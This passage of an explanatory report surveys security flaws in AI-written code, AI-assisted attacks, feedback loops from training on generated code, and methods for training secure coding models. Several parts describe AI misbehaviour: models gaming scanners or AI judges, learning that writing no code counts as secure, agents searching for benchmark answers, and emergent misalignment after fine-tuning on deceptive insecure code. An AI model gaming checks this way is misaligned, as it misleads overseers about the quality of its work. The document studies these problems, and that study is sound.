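Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security industry overreacted. The limited damage does not answer that question, because the emergency response may have prevented worse. Whittaker attributes the limited damage to advance work with hosting companies, but also to luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, reports that PHP fixed seven more critical flaws in November, one of them left by an incomplete October fix.

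PHP's developers could write one patch for everyone, which nobody could do for the 170 Lovable applications. The owners of those applications each had less to lose, though, and an attacker who broke into all 170 would have reached far fewer people than one with a reliable exploit for most of the web.

### How the cases compare

| Incident | Did AI write the flaw? | Did an attacker use AI to find or exploit it? | Did it matter that other programs shared the flaw? |
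|---|---|---|---|
| exploit_agent attacks | Not known | Yes | Yes, it targeted widely used applications |
| PaperCut attacks | Not known | Probably, after disclosure | Yes, hundreds of organisations ran the same product |
| Moltbook exposure | Yes, by the founder's account | Not known; human researchers reported it | No |
| Lovable exposures | Probably, though the standard setup may have contributed | Not known; a researcher reported them | Yes, one check worked on 170 applications |
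| Nx compromise | Not known | Not known; the malware used AI after the break-in | No, the harm spread through one package |
| PHP flaws | No | Reportedly, in at least one attack | Yes, much of the web runs PHP |

The cases with the best evidence of AI authorship are exposures that researchers found, while those with the best evidence of AI attackers involve widely used products. AI attackers may gain more from attacking popular software than from attacking vibe-coded applications. The pattern could also reflect uneven investigation, since security companies monitor popular products closely and publish what they find, while a small business may never notice that its booking system is leaking customers' details.

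### What case reports cannot show

Attackers rarely disclose their tools, so investigators usually learn about them through the attackers' mistakes. Google's researchers could describe exploit_agent in detail because its operator left the server open. Riley reports that autonomous attack tools are also easier to detect for now because they leave noisy traces. Careful attackers who use AI only to find a flaw, then exploit it by hand, may leave no sign of AI. The known cases are therefore probably an undercount of attacks that used AI, and careless attackers are probably overrepresented among them.

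When investigators don't have the attacker's tools, they have to infer the use of AI from the attacker's behaviour. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) covers an attack on a European government agency that Unit 42, a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, had linked to the PHP flaws. Unit 42 suspected an AI agent partly because the attacker's commands came in batches with labelled sections, which a model could read easily, but people write scripts that way too. Early reports can be wrong about the flaw as well as the tools. Unit 42 withdrew the link to the PHP flaws two days after publishing it, because it could not confirm how the attacker had got in.

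Authorship is just as hard to establish from the victim's side. A company that has lost customer data has legal and commercial reasons to say little about its code, and may not know which lines an AI assistant wrote. Founders who boast about building a service with AI are the exception. The Vibe Security Radar can trace some flaws to AI, but it does not show whether anyone attacked them.

Journalists and researchers also choose which cases to publicise, and an AI angle makes a breach more newsworthy. Suppose 100 services suffer similar breaches, and AI wrote the software for 10 of them. If half of those 10 cases get coverage but only one in 18 of the others does, five of each will be reported. AI-written software would then account for half of the reported breaches, although it was involved in only a tenth of all breaches.

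Other omissions have the opposite effect. Deng and colleagues found exploitable flaws in most of the live vibe-coded applications they inspected, but did not establish whether anyone else had exploited those flaws. Nobody is watching most such applications for intruders, so the lack of reported attacks on them is poor evidence that they are safe.

Even a complete list of breaches would leave out failed attacks, which matter for comparing how much effort it takes to find AI-written and human-written flaws. Researchers could record some of these failures by running AI-written and human-written versions of the same service side by side as decoys. The two versions would have to look equally attractive to attackers and run for the same length of time. Their logs would then show how often attackers succeeded against each version and how many attempts it took.

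## Whether insecure AI code makes later AI code worse

The claimed loop requires that flawed code lead AI to write more flaws than it otherwise would, either because later models train on that code or because an assistant is working in a project that contains it.

### How flawed code could reach the next model

The first version of The Stack, a collection of public code used to train several open models, held 6 terabytes in 358 programming languages, according to Ji and colleagues. People wrote most of the code in such early collections. If AI-written code has different flaws from human code, its growing share of newer collections will change the mix of flaws that later models learn from.

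The size of the effect depends on AI's share of the training data and on whether models add flaws to what they learn or remove them. Suppose 10% of human-written functions have a flaw, and a model writes flawed functions at k times the rate in its training data. If AI wrote a share a of that data, the next model's flaw rate is

k × [(1 − a) × 10% + a × the current model's flaw rate]

After many generations, the rate settles at these levels:

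| AI share of training data | Models add a tenth to the rate (k = 1.1) | Models cut the rate by a fifth (k = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11.0% | 8.0% |
| 30% | 11.5% | 7.4% |
| 80% | 18.3% | 4.4% |

In this example, a moderate share of AI-written code in the training data has little effect on security. A large share has a much bigger effect, but it improves security if models write safer code than they learned from. If models produce vulnerabilities at 1.1 times the rate in their training data, the rate keeps rising without leveling off only when AI writes more than about 91% of that data.

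Nobody outside the AI companies knows how much of the code in their training data was written by AI. Measurements of AI's share of new code on GitHub range from about 6% of commits to more than 40% of pull requests. Veracode says AI writes roughly half of the committed code in organisations that use AI coding tools, but much of that code is private. Training data includes decades of older code, so AI's share of it is probably smaller than its share of new code, though that could change quickly.

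Developers may also filter out some of the flawed code, but many no longer describe their training data in detail, according to *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI said only that GPT-4 learned from "a variety of licensed, created, and publicly available data sources". Ji and colleagues found that developers often disclosed little or nothing about whether they had tried to make their training code more secure. Some public code is insecure on purpose. TechRadar's *Why LLMs are plateauing* gives the example of WebGoat, an application that people attack to practise security skills. A model trained on WebGoat's code without information about its purpose may learn its flaws as normal programming.

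### Training models on their own code

Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) tested an extreme version of the training loop in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*. They had four small, openly available coding models each write thousands of programs, then selected 5,000 and used them to fine-tune (further train) the model that wrote them. They repeated this for five rounds, with several ways of choosing the programs.

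Every model ended below its starting score on tests of whether its code worked. With no filter, Qwen2.5-Coder's success rate on one set of problems fell from 37.2% to 4.3%. It ended at 9.8% when the researchers kept only programs that compiled, and at 12.2% when they kept only those the model rated highest. Code Llama's rate fell from 28.7% to 13.4% without a filter and to 17.1% with the compilation check.

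In the clearest failure of self-review, a model's approval scores for its own code rose while the code got worse. Song and colleagues proved why self-review can become useless as a filter on training data. A program's share of the next training set is proportional to p × r, where p is how often the model writes it and r is the chance that the reviewer accepts it. If the reviewer is equally likely to accept everything the model tends to write, r cancels out, and the next model learns from the same mix of code as it would without review.

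Evertz and colleagues also trained a code model repeatedly on its own output. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose over the generations. But neither result shows how security changes, and no published experiment appears to have trained successive models on generated code and counted the vulnerabilities in their output.

If models lose skill, their code could become more or less secure, since broken code may lack the flaws that working code would have. Repeatedly training models on their own output also tends to eliminate uncommon patterns, which could include both rare flaws and rare precautions. Models now usually avoid SQL injection but usually fail to prevent log injection, and this training might make both tendencies more consistent.

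These experiments are also far from normal practice, because the models learned from no new human-written code, which is an AI share of 100% in the equation above. Commercial developers can mix in human-written code and discard a new model that performs worse than the old one.

### What rising security scores rule out

Veracode's average pass rate rose in October 2026, and newer models did better than older ones in the tests by Santos de Moura and colleagues. Both results count against the training loop being the main influence on security, because we would then expect newer models to be getting worse.

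A weaker loop could still exist, because better training methods may have outweighed any harm from AI-written data. Models released in 2026 may also have learned mostly from code that people wrote before agents became common. To measure the loop, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with AI-written code in its data and one without.

Some flaws have become more common in newer models, but contamination is not the obvious cause. Santos de Moura and colleagues looked at a task in which a program searches text for something the user supplies. Earlier flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek wrote programs that searched for the input as literal text. The newest models write programs that treat the input as a pattern to match, which makes the search more flexible but also lets an attacker supply a pattern that takes an enormous amount of computing to check.

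There is some evidence that code security declined between generations of older models. *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* found that GPT-4o wrote vulnerable code more often than GPT-3.5-turbo, and Llama 3 models more often than the earlier Code Llama. The study covered only eight models, and its researchers warned that training data and methods had changed between generations. Code Llama was also specialized for coding, unlike Llama 3. All of these models predate the recent surge in AI-written code, so the surge can't explain the difference.

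In the TechRadar article, a Veracode executive blamed the earlier lack of progress on training data that had changed little and contained more and more AI-written code. The executive gave no measurements to support this, and models that simply copied flaws from their training data, with no feedback loop, would also have flat scores.

### Showing a model flawed code

The project loop is easier to test, because researchers can change the code a model sees without retraining it. In *SoK: Understanding (New) Security Issues Across AI4Code Use Cases*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested six models this way, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose 200 C and C++ functions with known vulnerabilities and a patched version of each. They showed each model one version and asked it to write a different function in the same style. An AI judge then checked the new function for the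 type of flaw in the original.

On average, the new functions had the flaw 48.7% of the time after a vulnerable example and 45.4% after a patched one. The 45.4% baseline is for models given patched code, not models given no example. The difference ranged from 1 percentage point for GPT-4o to 5.5 for Gemini, and was not statistically significant for any model. Wu, Li and colleagues concluded that the models did not systematically learn vulnerabilities from the examples. Other prompt wordings gave similar results, including one that told the models to copy the example's approach to error handling, "or lack thereof".

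The small average difference is the net result of many changes in both directions. For a typical model, about 48 functions had the flaw only when the example was vulnerable, and about 31 had it only when the example was patched. Almost any change to an example will alter what a model writes, so some functions will gain a flaw and others will lose one. Only the difference between the two groups suggests that vulnerable examples do harm, and counting just the 48 would greatly overstate that harm.

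That difference is uncertain. The two counts imply about 17 extra flawed functions per model, or 8 percentage points, but the published rates imply only six or seven. With 200 functions in each group, the test could reliably detect only a rise of about 14 points or more. The rates for all six models moved in the same direction, which is suggestive, but the models worked from the same functions. The experiment makes a very large effect unlikely, but a modest one is still possible.

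It also covers only part of what happens in a project. A model writing an unrelated function may have no reason to copy the faulty lines, but an assistant adding a title search to the library's website has good reason to copy the surname search.

### Ten rounds of revision

Studies of repeated revision seem to contradict the exposure experiment. Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, started with ten C and Java programs that scanners and experts had judged secure. They asked GPT-4o to improve each program over ten rounds, with no human review between rounds. They did this for each of four kinds of request, which produced 400 revised programs.

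The average number of flaws per program rose from 2.1 in the first rounds to 4.7 in rounds three to seven and 6.2 in the last three. Requests for new features led to 158 distinct flaws, requests for speed to 124, and vague requests to improve the code to 67. Even requests for better security led to 38. One database program handled visitors' text safely at first. By the second round, GPT-4o had removed this protection to simplify the code, and by the fourth it was building commands by joining pieces of text, the same mistake as in the library's surname box.

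The study's best-known figure, a 37.6% increase in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds, is hard to interpret. The original programs had no known flaws, so the increase must be relative to some later point, and the count could not have fallen at first. Programs that began with flaws might have improved.

*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with more models, found a smaller problem. It tested ten rounds of revision on 24 Python and Java programs. With GPT-4o, 43.7% of the sequences ended with more scanner warnings than they started with. For three other models, the researchers counted only serious flaws, and the share was 10.5% for GPT-5-Nano, 6.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% for DeepSeek-V3. Because the counts differ, these figures don't show that the other models were safer than GPT-4o.

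These percentages also leave out the sequences that improved. With revision, the average number of flaws the scanner found per program rose by 0.13 for GPT-5-Nano, hardly changed for Claude, and fell by 0.13 for DeepSeek.

The scanner missed other damage. In one case, a model asked to simplify the code deleted a function that checked users' input. The remaining code matched no known bad pattern, so the scanner raised no warning. Chen and colleagues also tried rejecting any revision that added scanner warnings. An AI reviewer found hidden security losses in 20 of 96 sequences (20.8%) with this check and 12 of 96 (12.5%) without it, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers also prohibited deleting the program's existing protections, the rate fell to 2.1%.

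### Why flaws can accumulate without spreading

The exposure experiment tests whether a flaw in existing code makes the next piece of code more likely to have one, while the revision studies count the flaws in a program after many changes. Flaws can accumulate even if none of them makes another more likely, because each revision can introduce new ones and many stay in the code.

For example, an assistant might repair a tenth of a program's flaws in each round and add one new flaw, however many the program already has. A program that started with none would have about two flaws after two rounds, four after five, and six or seven after ten. These counts are close to what Shukla and colleagues found, even though existing flaws have no effect on new ones in this example.

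If existing flaws caused new ones, the number of flaws should rise faster over time. In Shukla and colleagues' results, the average count rose by roughly 0.7 flaws a round between the early and middle rounds, then slowed to about 0.4 a round, although they describe the results as accelerating. Repairs could have hidden some feedback, but accumulation alone is enough to explain the results.

Cleaning up old code would be especially valuable if flaws spread, because removing one early would prevent others. If flaws only accumulate, checking each change matters more. To find out which is happening, researchers could give agents two copies of a project, one with a planted flaw, and have them add the same features to both. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) already has agents repeatedly extend their own code as requirements change, but it measures repetitive code and growing complexity rather than security.

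### Wider effects of training on insecure code

Training on insecure code can also change how a model behaves outside programming. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users insecure code without warning them. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The effect did not appear when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so the apparent deception seems to have mattered more than the flaws themselves. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner and colleagues produced similar behaviour in much smaller models by training them on bad medical advice and other harmful guidance.

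Wu, Li and colleagues tried the reverse, fine-tuning two models on internet comments and then testing their code. They reported 16% more vulnerabilities after ordinary comments and 34% more after toxic ones. But most of the warnings came from Pylint, a general code-quality checker, even with some of its unrelated checks switched off. After the Llama model's shortest training, Pylint's warning rate was 17.5% with toxic comments and 13.7% with ordinary ones. The rate from Bandit, which looks specifically for security problems, was slightly lower with toxic comments (0.95%) than with ordinary ones (1.2%).

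Ordinary contamination differs from these experiments. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a finished model on examples that all had the same harmful pattern. In public repositories, accidental flaws are scattered among huge amounts of harmless code, usually without any conversation in which an assistant misleads a user. Developers also normally train a model in how to behave after it has learned from such code. A model could pick up bad programming habits from contaminated data without becoming hostile or deceptive.

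## Whether training coding assistants should target attack surface

If a model can learn bad habits from insecure code, it should be able to learn better ones from secure code. Researchers have tried this in several ways since 2023, almost always to reduce the number of flaws in each program. Training could also aim to reduce the number of points in a program that an outsider can reach, or how often the same flaw recurs across programs.

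### One request and three aims

Suppose the library asks an assistant for a web application where new readers upload a photo of their proof of address. An insecure version might save each file under the name the visitor gave it, in a folder whose contents the server can run. A visitor could then choose a name that puts the file in the wrong place (path traversal, CWE-22) or upload a program instead of a photo (CWE-434).

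Training for fewer flaws would lead the assistant to write code that names the files itself, accepts only images, stores them where the server can't run them, and shows them only to library staff. The pages would be the same as before.

An assistant trained to minimize attack surface would leave out features the library didn't ask for, which it might otherwise add, such as a public list of recent uploads, an option to fetch a photo from a web address, and a debugging page. Attackers can't use features that don't exist, so leaving them out protects the library even from flaws that nobody has thought of.

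Repetition matters when a thousand organisations ask a coding assistant for something similar and the same mistake appears in all their upload pages. It can't be judged from a single application. The model's developer could train the model to avoid that mistake or to write upload code differently each time. Varying the code would not by itself make flaws rarer, but it would make an attack on one application harder to reuse on the others.

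Removing entry points can reduce risk as much as making flaws less likely. If an application has 12 entry points, each with an independent 5% chance of an exploitable flaw, the chance of at least one flaw is 46%. Halving the chance of a flaw at each entry point lowers this to about 26%, and so does removing half the entry points, although the application may need all 12.

### Learning from security fixes

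Early training methods used security fixes, which provide two versions of the same code, one with a flaw and one without. *Large Language Models for Code* (2023) introduced SVEN, which leaves the model unchanged and trains a prefix, a short sequence of numbers that the model processes before each request. The prefix steers the model towards code like the repaired versions. According to Livshits, SVEN raised the share of secure programs from one model from 59% to 92%. The model lost some of its ability to write working code. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) report in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* that it solved 11.7% of a set of standard programming problems on the first try with SVEN and 14.0% without it.

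*Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (2024) introduced SafeCoder, which mixes security fixes into the examples that teach a model to follow instructions. Models trained this way wrote secure code about 90% of the time across 60 test scenarios, roughly 30% better than models trained without it. The paper reports no loss of general usefulness.

Later tests on newer models found large losses. Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025), in *PurpCode*, applied SafeCoder to a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, and its score on standard programming problems fell from 79.9% to 48.8%. The model also answered only 26% of harmless requests that resembled requests for help with cyberattacks, down from 90%. Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, found a smaller loss on a Qwen coding model, from 79.9% to 62.1%, but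 a gain on the older CodeLlama, from 26.0% to 34.9%. Both teams were comparing SafeCoder with their own competing methods, but the results suggest that SafeCoder's effect on programming performance depends heavily on the model, perhaps because a strong model has more skill to lose.

### Rewarding secure code

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same request and an automatic checker scores them. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones.

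Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecureVibe*, used rewards based on tests. Their agent gets −1 if it produces no code change, −0.75 if the change can't be applied to the project, and −0.5 if it fails both the functional and the security tests. Code that works but is insecure gets 0.5, and code that works and is secure gets 1. The training method compares each answer with the others in its group:

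advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

For example, suppose a broken answer earns −0.5, two insecure answers earn 0.5 each, and a secure answer earns 1. The average is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.54, so the broken answer has an advantage of about −1.61, the insecure ones 0.23 each, and the secure one 1.15. Training mildly encourages the insecure answers because they score above the group average. If all four answers had been insecure, their rewards would have been the same and the model would have had no differences to learn from. This is a serious limitation because success can be rare. About 30% of the agent's attempts passed both kinds of test on one set of training tasks, and only 15% did on a harder set.

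*SecureCodeRL* (2026) uses a scanner as the checker and gives a lower reward to code that passes its functional tests but triggers serious warnings.

Wu, Du and colleagues trained an AI judge instead, because scanners are slow, recognise a limited range of flaws and often can't analyse a code fragment. Their reward formula also shows how researchers try to prevent a model from becoming secure by doing nothing:

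reward = F + V + L + V × L × (1 + S)

F is 1 if the answer has the right format. V is 2 if the judge finds the code secure and 0 otherwise. L is 1 if the code is about as long as the model's original answer, and negative if it is much shorter or longer. S ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the code's structure matches that of the original answer. A secure program with the usual length and structure scores 8, and an insecure one of the usual length scores 2. An empty program scores −3 even though it has no flaws.

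With this reward, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters wrote secure code 54.0% of the time, up from 47.6%, while its average score for working code fell from 57.3% to 56.3%. Averaged over four sets of labelled code, about 41% of the judge's warnings were false alarms, and it missed 19% of the flaws.

In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) rewarded code for surviving attacks. Their system, FALCON, has an AI write scripts that give the program hostile input, then runs the scripts in an isolated environment and records what happens. During training, it uses fixed rules to determine whether the record shows a security violation. It also discards scripts that fake a success, for example by performing the forbidden action themselves.

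They trained two small Qwen models with six security rewards, each combined with a reward for passing functional tests. The table shows how often the trained models' code was both working and secure, according to tests not used in training.

| Security reward | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| AI judge | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| Scanner and AI judge | 38.0% | 56.9% |
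| Attacks | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| Attacks and scanner | 57.3% | 70.9% |
| Attacks and AI judge | 52.0% | 77.3% |

Every model's reward kept rising during training. But when the smaller model trained with only the scanner or only the AI judge, its score on the separate tests eventually fell. It was learning to satisfy the checker without writing more secure code. Adding attacks to either reward helped much more than combining the scanner with the judge. FALCON's creators ran this comparison themselves and tested only small models.

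### Training models to reason about security

Models that reason in text before answering can avoid many security flaws when a user asks for secure code. Several projects have tried to make them do this without being asked.

Liu and colleagues' method, PurpCode, has two stages. In the first, the model answers requests after being given the relevant security rules. The researchers keep the answers that pass automatic checks, then fine-tune the model to produce similar reasoning with only a short reminder. The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which a scanner, functional tests and AI judges check the model's answers. Here the model learned that "generating no code is always 'secure'", so the researchers gave the full reward only for secure code and 0.8 for a refusal. PurpCode had little effect on the 14-billion-parameter model's general skill. The model scored 82.4% with PurpCode and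 79.9% without it on one set of programming problems, and 66.4% and 68.5% on another.

In *SecPI*, Wang, Mündler and colleagues (2026) used a simpler method. They picked 1,327 exercises from a public programming collection where a careless solution could have a security flaw. A stronger model solved each one, following instructions to list the CWE types that might apply, draft the code and revise it. The researchers then fine-tuned other models on the exercises, reasoning and solutions but left out the instructions, so the trained models reason about security without being asked.

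One of them, QwQ 32B, wrote working and secure code for 62.2% of CWEval's tasks, up from 48.2% before the training. The gain was smaller on BaxBench, which tests whole applications, where its score rose from about 18% to 22%. Training cost less than $100. Its effect on ordinary programming problems ranged from a 6.8% loss to a 2% gain across the four models tested. Training only on injection flaws also improved QwQ's handling of memory errors, so the model seems to have learned more than fixes for specific flaws.

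SecureVibe applies the idea to agents. Wang, Peng and colleagues first studied how GPT-5.6 Sol and a smaller Qwen model worked on tasks in existing projects. Among GPT-5.6 Sol's working solutions, the secure ones more often came from attempts in which the model had planned for the relevant risk, written a protection against it and tested that protection. Writing the protection correlated most strongly with passing the security tests (0.47), followed by planning (0.29) and testing (0.20).

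They therefore trained the Qwen model on four kinds of task: ordinary coding, coding with a hint about the likely flaw, identifying security requirements, and writing security tests. Training only on examples of secure code raised the share of working answers on one benchmark from 58% to 62%, but lowered the share that were both working and secure from 13% to 9%.

After this first stage, the researchers tried both reinforcement learning and self-teaching. In self-teaching, one copy of the model sees a security hint, and a second copy is trained to bring its predictions closer to the first copy's without seeing the hint. This method provides guidance even when every attempt fails. It worked better than reinforcement learning for path traversal and file uploads, the two dangers in the library's application. The training tasks did not include file-upload flaws, but the hints about path traversal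 explained how to keep files inside an allowed folder, which may have helped with uploads.

On tasks with flaw types absent from training, the share of the self-taught model's answers that both worked and were secure rose from 7.7% to 19.2% in existing projects, but only from 10.7% to 13.6% in applications built from scratch. Security training also improved ordinary programming. After the first training stage, the model fixed 65.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of software repair, up from 60.9%.

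It is harder to tell what the companies behind the leading assistants do in training. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* describes a tool that looks for flaws in existing code. Over 30 days, the tool scanned more than 1.2 million commits and reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings, about one per 100 commits, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI joins the race in AI-assisted code security*. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic had announced a similar tool, Claude Code Security, shortly before. Such tools can catch flaws in code an assistant has written, but they don't reduce the number of flaws the assistant writes.

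Rising scores on Veracode's tests and CWEval suggest that some companies' training has improved, but they don't show what the companies changed. *SecureForge* (2026) tested leading models and concluded that existing safety training "does not adequately address" accidental flaws.

### Whether anyone trains for a smaller attack surface

No published training method appears to reward a smaller attack surface. SecureVibe bases its reward on tests, PurpCode bases its code-security reward on a scanner, and FALCON bases its reward on attacks. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) combines rewards for format, syntax, similarity to a known solution, automated code checks and test results. None of these rewards counts the points an outsider can reach.

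Wu, Du and colleagues' formula may even help preserve unnecessary entry points. If the model's original answer to the library included a debugging page, removing the page would change the program's structure and reduce S. A secure version that kept the page would therefore score higher than an equally secure version without it. The length limit discourages large additions, but only relative to the original answer.

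OpenAI's tool comes closer. SecurityWeek reports that it builds a threat model covering a system's role, trusted components and exposures, and uses it to look for flaws. A similar threat model could help an assistant decide which pages to leave out.

There is a good argument for trying to train assistants to reduce attack surface, because broken access control was the most common type of flaw in the live applications that Deng and colleagues inspected. An assistant that built fewer pages, and required a login for each unless told otherwise, would have fewer chances to make this mistake. But a reward for fewer entry points would have the same loophole as a reward for fewer flaws, because an application with no pages would score best. The reward would have to penalise only entry points that the request didn't call for, and separate tests would have to confirm that the requested ones worked.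 Someone would also have to decide what each request called for, which is difficult when users describe what they want in one sentence.

### The case for training

The strongest argument for training is that it reaches people who never ask for security. A shop owner who builds a booking system by prompting an AI assistant is unlikely to know what path traversal is, let alone ask the assistant to prevent it. Wang, Mündler and colleagues make this argument against relying on security prompts, and found that one such prompt made two OpenAI models 4% to 6% worse at ordinary programming. *SecureForge* found that leading models still wrote vulnerable code more than 13% of the time even when users asked for secure code and supplied a scanner's guidelines.

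One change to a model also affects everything it writes afterwards. If 1% of the 100,000 applications that Lovable's users create each day had a particular upload flaw, halving that rate would prevent 500 flawed applications a day.

Developers can also change the default without retraining by improving the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. *SecureForge* used automated search to find system prompts that reduced flaws by up to 48% without making the code less likely to pass its functional tests. A new prompt is quicker to deploy than a new model, and a provider could apply it for every user.

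Researchers disagree about how early security training has to start. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) argues that once a model has learned insecure patterns from public code, later training is "an uphill battle", so developers should filter the data first. But SecPI's gains from 1,327 exercises suggest that models have already learned a good deal about secure programming and mainly need training to apply it.

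### Objections to training for security

A model may learn to satisfy the scanner instead of writing secure code. Tessa and colleagues tested SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec (which rewrites prompts) on Python tasks with tests for function and security. The scanner CodeQL rated 65% to 98% of the expected programs secure, but only 3% to 13% passed the tests. Between 37% and 60% did not run properly, and a broken program often contains nothing for a scanner to flag.

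The study somewhat exaggerates the problem. The models were old and often failed at ordinary programming. The comparison also didn't include the same models without security training, so it can't show that the training broke the code. Some of the figures are inconsistent too. The share of programs that passed the tests and three other checks is higher than the share that passed the tests alone, which is impossible.

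PurpCode's results support the objection more clearly. On a benchmark scored by CodeQL, the 14-billion-parameter model's share of secure code rose from 40% to 98%. On the Python part of CWEval, which also runs the code, it rose only from 48% to 52%. All the published scores for that part are multiples of four, which fits 25 tasks, so the gain was probably one task. Reinforcement learning had used a scanner other than CodeQL, so the model had learned something that helped its code pass scanners in general but made little difference when the code ran.

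The best reply is to run the code and attack it during training, as Le and colleagues did. This makes cheating harder, but a model could still learn to defend only against the attacks used in training. Le and colleagues acknowledge that reusing attack scripts may encourage this and suggest replacing them regularly. Developers should also evaluate a model with tests that were not used in its training, and make sure it can't look up the answers. Wang, Peng and colleagues had to restrict their agents' internet access during one benchmark because the agents kept searching for the original fixes.

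Another objection is that if companies train against the same scanners, their models may be left with the same flaws. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites a large study of C programs in which nine models made broadly the same errors. Training against shared scanners could increase this overlap. In Le and colleagues' tests on labelled cases, CodeQL missed 66% of the insecure ones, so many flaws would remain even if a model learned to avoid everything CodeQL detects.

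Suppose two models each have ten insecure habits, four of them in common, and a scanner detects only the other six in each. After both companies train against the scanner, only the four shared habits remain. The models' overlap has risen from 40% to 100%, but the total number of distinct habits has fallen from 16 to four. Attackers have gained nothing new to exploit and have lost the other 12 habits. The training is still worthwhile in this case, but it makes software look safer than it is to anyone who checks it with the same scanner. No published study has measured whether such training makes different companies' models more alike in their flaws. Using several kinds of checker would reduce the risk.

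Security training can also make code less likely to work. Wu, Du and colleagues found that two earlier methods, SafeCoder and ProSec, lowered a combined score for function and security by 14% to 54%, because the broken code outweighed the gain in security. Users who get broken code may switch to another assistant. But newer methods have done much less harm to function, and SecureVibe improved both ordinary programming and security. Researchers have mostly tested these methods on models far weaker than the commercial leaders, so it is unknown how much function leading assistants would lose.

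### Diversity as a goal

Training assistants to write more varied code, the remedy implied by monoculture theory, can make the code less secure. A model trained to avoid repeating itself might replace prepared statements with several homemade protections against SQL injection, some of which would fail. Each would also be harder for reviewers and scanners to recognise than a prepared statement.

When Wu, Du and colleagues removed the reward for keeping the structure of a model's original answer, the share of secure answers rose by two percentage points, but the score for working code fell by 5.6. They suggest that freedom to restructure a program helps a model find security fixes but breaks more code. The experiment has limited bearing here because it didn't measure diversity, and a model could restructure all its programs in the same way.

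Supporters of diversity can reply that useful variation doesn't have to change the protections. Forrest and colleagues varied how programs used memory without changing what the programs did. In the library's application, the assistant could generate random file names and a different secret key for each installation. Such variation makes an attack harder to transfer, and programmers already know how to do it safely.

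Removing a repeated flaw from upload code is better than spreading the risk over many untested versions. If an assistant has to reuse code, it should call a maintained library, so that one fix can reach every application that uses it.

### Alternatives to training

Livshits argues that training and AI review only make flaws less likely, while attackers need just one remaining flaw. He wants "hard, non-probabilistic constraints" that prevent a model from producing code that breaks a security rule. For example, the system could require a check before every access to a list of values, or require that any text be cleaned before it appears in a web page.

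Most language models write a program piece by piece, which makes it difficult to apply security rules during generation. If the first half of a program doesn't sanitize user input, it is too early to reject the program because the second half might. Livshits therefore favours diffusion models, which draft a whole program and then refine it, so the system can apply rules to the complete draft. The approach suits flaws that a small local change can fix, including memory errors, cross-site scripting and path traversal. Livshits cites a database in which most security fixes were one or two lines long. The approach is less suited to deciding who may see a library reader's documents, because no general rule contains the library's policy. His paper argues for the proposed system but doesn't test it.

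Checking code as the assistant writes it is easier to add to existing tools. In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) had four Claude models write programs for 26 requests and then repair them using an AI review and information about known attacks. The repairs reduced the average number of scanner findings per program by 42%, from 1.34 to 0.78. When the repairs also used the scanners' findings, the reduction was 57%, partly because the same scanners were used to measure the result. Between 15% and 22% of the repairs introduced a new type of finding, and Surikov didn't test whether the programs still worked.

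How much a model's repairs improve its code depends heavily on which check provides the feedback. Le and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini five rounds to repair its answers to CWEval. Feedback from FALCON's attacks raised the share that were both working and secure from 61% to 87%, while feedback from CodeQL raised it by about seven percentage points. An AI judge that read the code reported a 16-point improvement in security, but separate tests showed none. Gains were smaller in existing projects, where GPT-5.4's score rose from 20% to 25% with FALCON. Attack-based checks suit flaws with a visible effect, such as a crash, an injected command or a file in the wrong folder.

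Safer frameworks and hosting defaults take the decision away from the model. For example, the design of the Python library for checking signed tokens made insecure programs rare in Santos de Moura and colleagues' tests. A web framework can also clean text automatically to prevent cross-site scripting. Such defaults protect human-written code as well.

Hosting services can also reduce attack surface directly. They could keep each new application private until its owner publishes it, refuse to run uploaded files, and block access to a database until someone writes rules for it. Blocking database access by default would have prevented the exposure at Moltbook and many of the exposures Palmer found in Lovable's applications. Such defaults are less useful when an application needs to be open, because its owner may switch off a protection that gets in the way.

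Human review suits decisions that depend on what the owner wants. Surikov warns that AI writes code faster than people can review it and that reviewers tend to trust that code too much. Livshits doubts that vibe coders will examine anything carefully when they habitually accept every change. They might still be able to review a short list of an application's entry points and who can use each one. The library's manager may not recognise path traversal in code, but can say whether strangers should be allowed to open readers' proof of address.
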